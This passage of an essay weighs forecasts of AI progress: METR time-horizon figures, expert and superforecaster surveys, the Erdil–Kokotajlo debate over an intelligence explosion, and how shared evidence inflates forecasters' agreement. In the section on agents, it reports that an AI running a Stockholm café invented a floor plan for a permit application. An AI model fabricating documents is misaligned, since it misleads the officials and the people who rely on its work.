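The survey's forecasts of time horizons were too slow. The median expert expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. During the survey, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, nearly as long as both groups expected for the end of the year. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings from that figure, so even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, models would reach it in early 2027.

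The panel may still be right about AGI despite underestimating benchmark scores, because some forecasters expect high scores but consider them weak evidence of how well AI can do real work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which 421 people predicted events in 2025. People who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. One year of predictions therefore gives little reason to trust either group's long-range dates over the other's.

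The median forecaster in that survey also underestimated two of the dangerous capabilities it asked about. The best score on a test of professional hacking challenges was 82%, compared with a forecast of 62%. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. They also underestimated revenue, predicting $16 billion a year for three leading companies that reached $30.4 billion.

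METR (2025) ran a pilot study with 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters to look for evidence that would change their minds. The experts gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple in speed before 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. Assuming AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, while the experts hardly changed theirs. Excellent results on day-long research tasks would have changed neither group's estimate much, because many of the forecasters already expected such results by 2027.

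Anthropic's recent doubling doesn't mean that this threefold acceleration is close, because the survey's baseline was growth from 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimates that growth at 35-fold a year. Its example of a doubled pace is 81-fold a year, which is only about 1.2 times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

LEAP's forecasts of harm are more worrying than its AGI dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Such an event could be far smaller than the catastrophes that AI companies' safety thresholds cover, but the panel evidently thinks serious harm could come before AGI.

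### The case for longer timelines

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

Erdil's main doubt is about the feedback loop. For an explosion, AI would have to keep finding much more efficient ways to use a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Each improvement would have to make the next one possible until efficiency had risen by many factors of ten. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that this will happen. If it doesn't, progress will still depend on more chips and data, which take years to accumulate.

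A median of 2040 is therefore compatible with a substantial near-term risk. If an explosion would quickly lead to full automation, Erdil assigns about 20 percentage points of probability to the next two years and only 30 to the following eleven. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that serious preparation is needed even if the lower figure is right.

If no explosion happens before 2029, that will be only modest evidence for Erdil's view over Kokotajlo's, since Erdil considers this outcome 80% likely and Kokotajlo considers it less than 50% likely. More specific predictions could help distinguish their views sooner. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

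Another argument for later dates is that agents are still poor at long, open-ended work. Wiblin describes a simulation in which models run a vending machine business. The models typically finished with about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier, but the simulation's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. In Stockholm, an AI manager hired staff for a real café and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, but in two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The manager also invented a floor plan for a permit application. On a benchmark of month-long office projects, Claude Fable 5 fully completed only about 3% of tasks.

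Many new cafés lose money under human managers too, so this café alone proves little. The broader concern is that training depends on quick, reliable feedback, while the results of a business decision may take months to appear and still be hard to interpret. Wiblin points out that nobody knows how much training on coding improves performance on this kind of work, or whether the gap between performance on coding and on business decisions is closing.

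How much this matters for dangerous capabilities depends on whether AI research is more like mathematics or more like running a business. Patel thinks AI research is close enough to mathematics that AI could automate it while still being bad at most other jobs, and that the resulting progress would then fix those weaknesses. But if directing research is more like running a business, coding agents could become excellent programmers while people remain in charge of the slowest part of AI research.

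Wiblin finds automated research plausible by 2028 but also sees a real chance that it takes until the mid-2030s. By 2030, AI companies may be using such a large share of the world's chips that they can no longer grow by taking chips from other industries. Progress might then slow, so a forecaster could consistently give a high chance of automated research before 2030 and a much lower chance in each year after that.

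### Forecasts that rest on the same evidence

Mowshowitz describes many people revising their timelines in response to METR's assessment. Cotra, Davidson, Patel and the AI Futures Project all cited it within two weeks. They were reacting to the same evidence, so their agreement counts for much less than four separate investigations would.

The forecaster in the earlier example raises the chance of AI's 1.7-fold speed-up from 4% to 29% after reading METR's assessment. If this forecaster then learns that Cotra also believes the assessment, and treats her opinion as a second, equally strong piece of evidence, the probability rises to 81%, even though nobody has collected new data.

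Averaging forecasts doesn't remove an error that all the forecasters share. Suppose a forecaster's date is typically wrong by about 12 months because of faults in the evidence all the forecasters share, and by another 12 months because of personal judgement. The combined error is about 17 months. Averaging five forecasters reduces it only to about 13 months, because they all rely on the same evidence. If their errors were completely independent, it would fall to about 8 months.

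The forecasters also influence one another directly. Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with modelling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Patel wrote significant parts of the November essay with Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Such exchanges can catch mistakes but can also spread untested assumptions. Lifland and colleagues published their new dates only five days after METR's assessment, and warned that they might have made some modelling errors in their hurry.

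The earlier revisions drew on more varied evidence. Karpathy had used the new agents, Greenblatt had run experiments with them, and Wiblin considered revenue and real businesses as well as benchmarks. But all of these revisions still depended heavily on a few Claude and OpenAI models, and METR's time horizons influenced several of them. Patel's evidence from mathematics is the most independent of Anthropic's internal data, but it doesn't measure how fast AI research is progressing.

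Forecasters can also read the same evidence differently. Erdil debated Kokotajlo three weeks after METR published its assessment and still considered an explosion before 2029 unlikely. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether chips and data will limit automated research. LEAP's most recent survey question about AGI dates was in May, so its results can't yet show whether METR's assessment changed the views of a wider group of experts.
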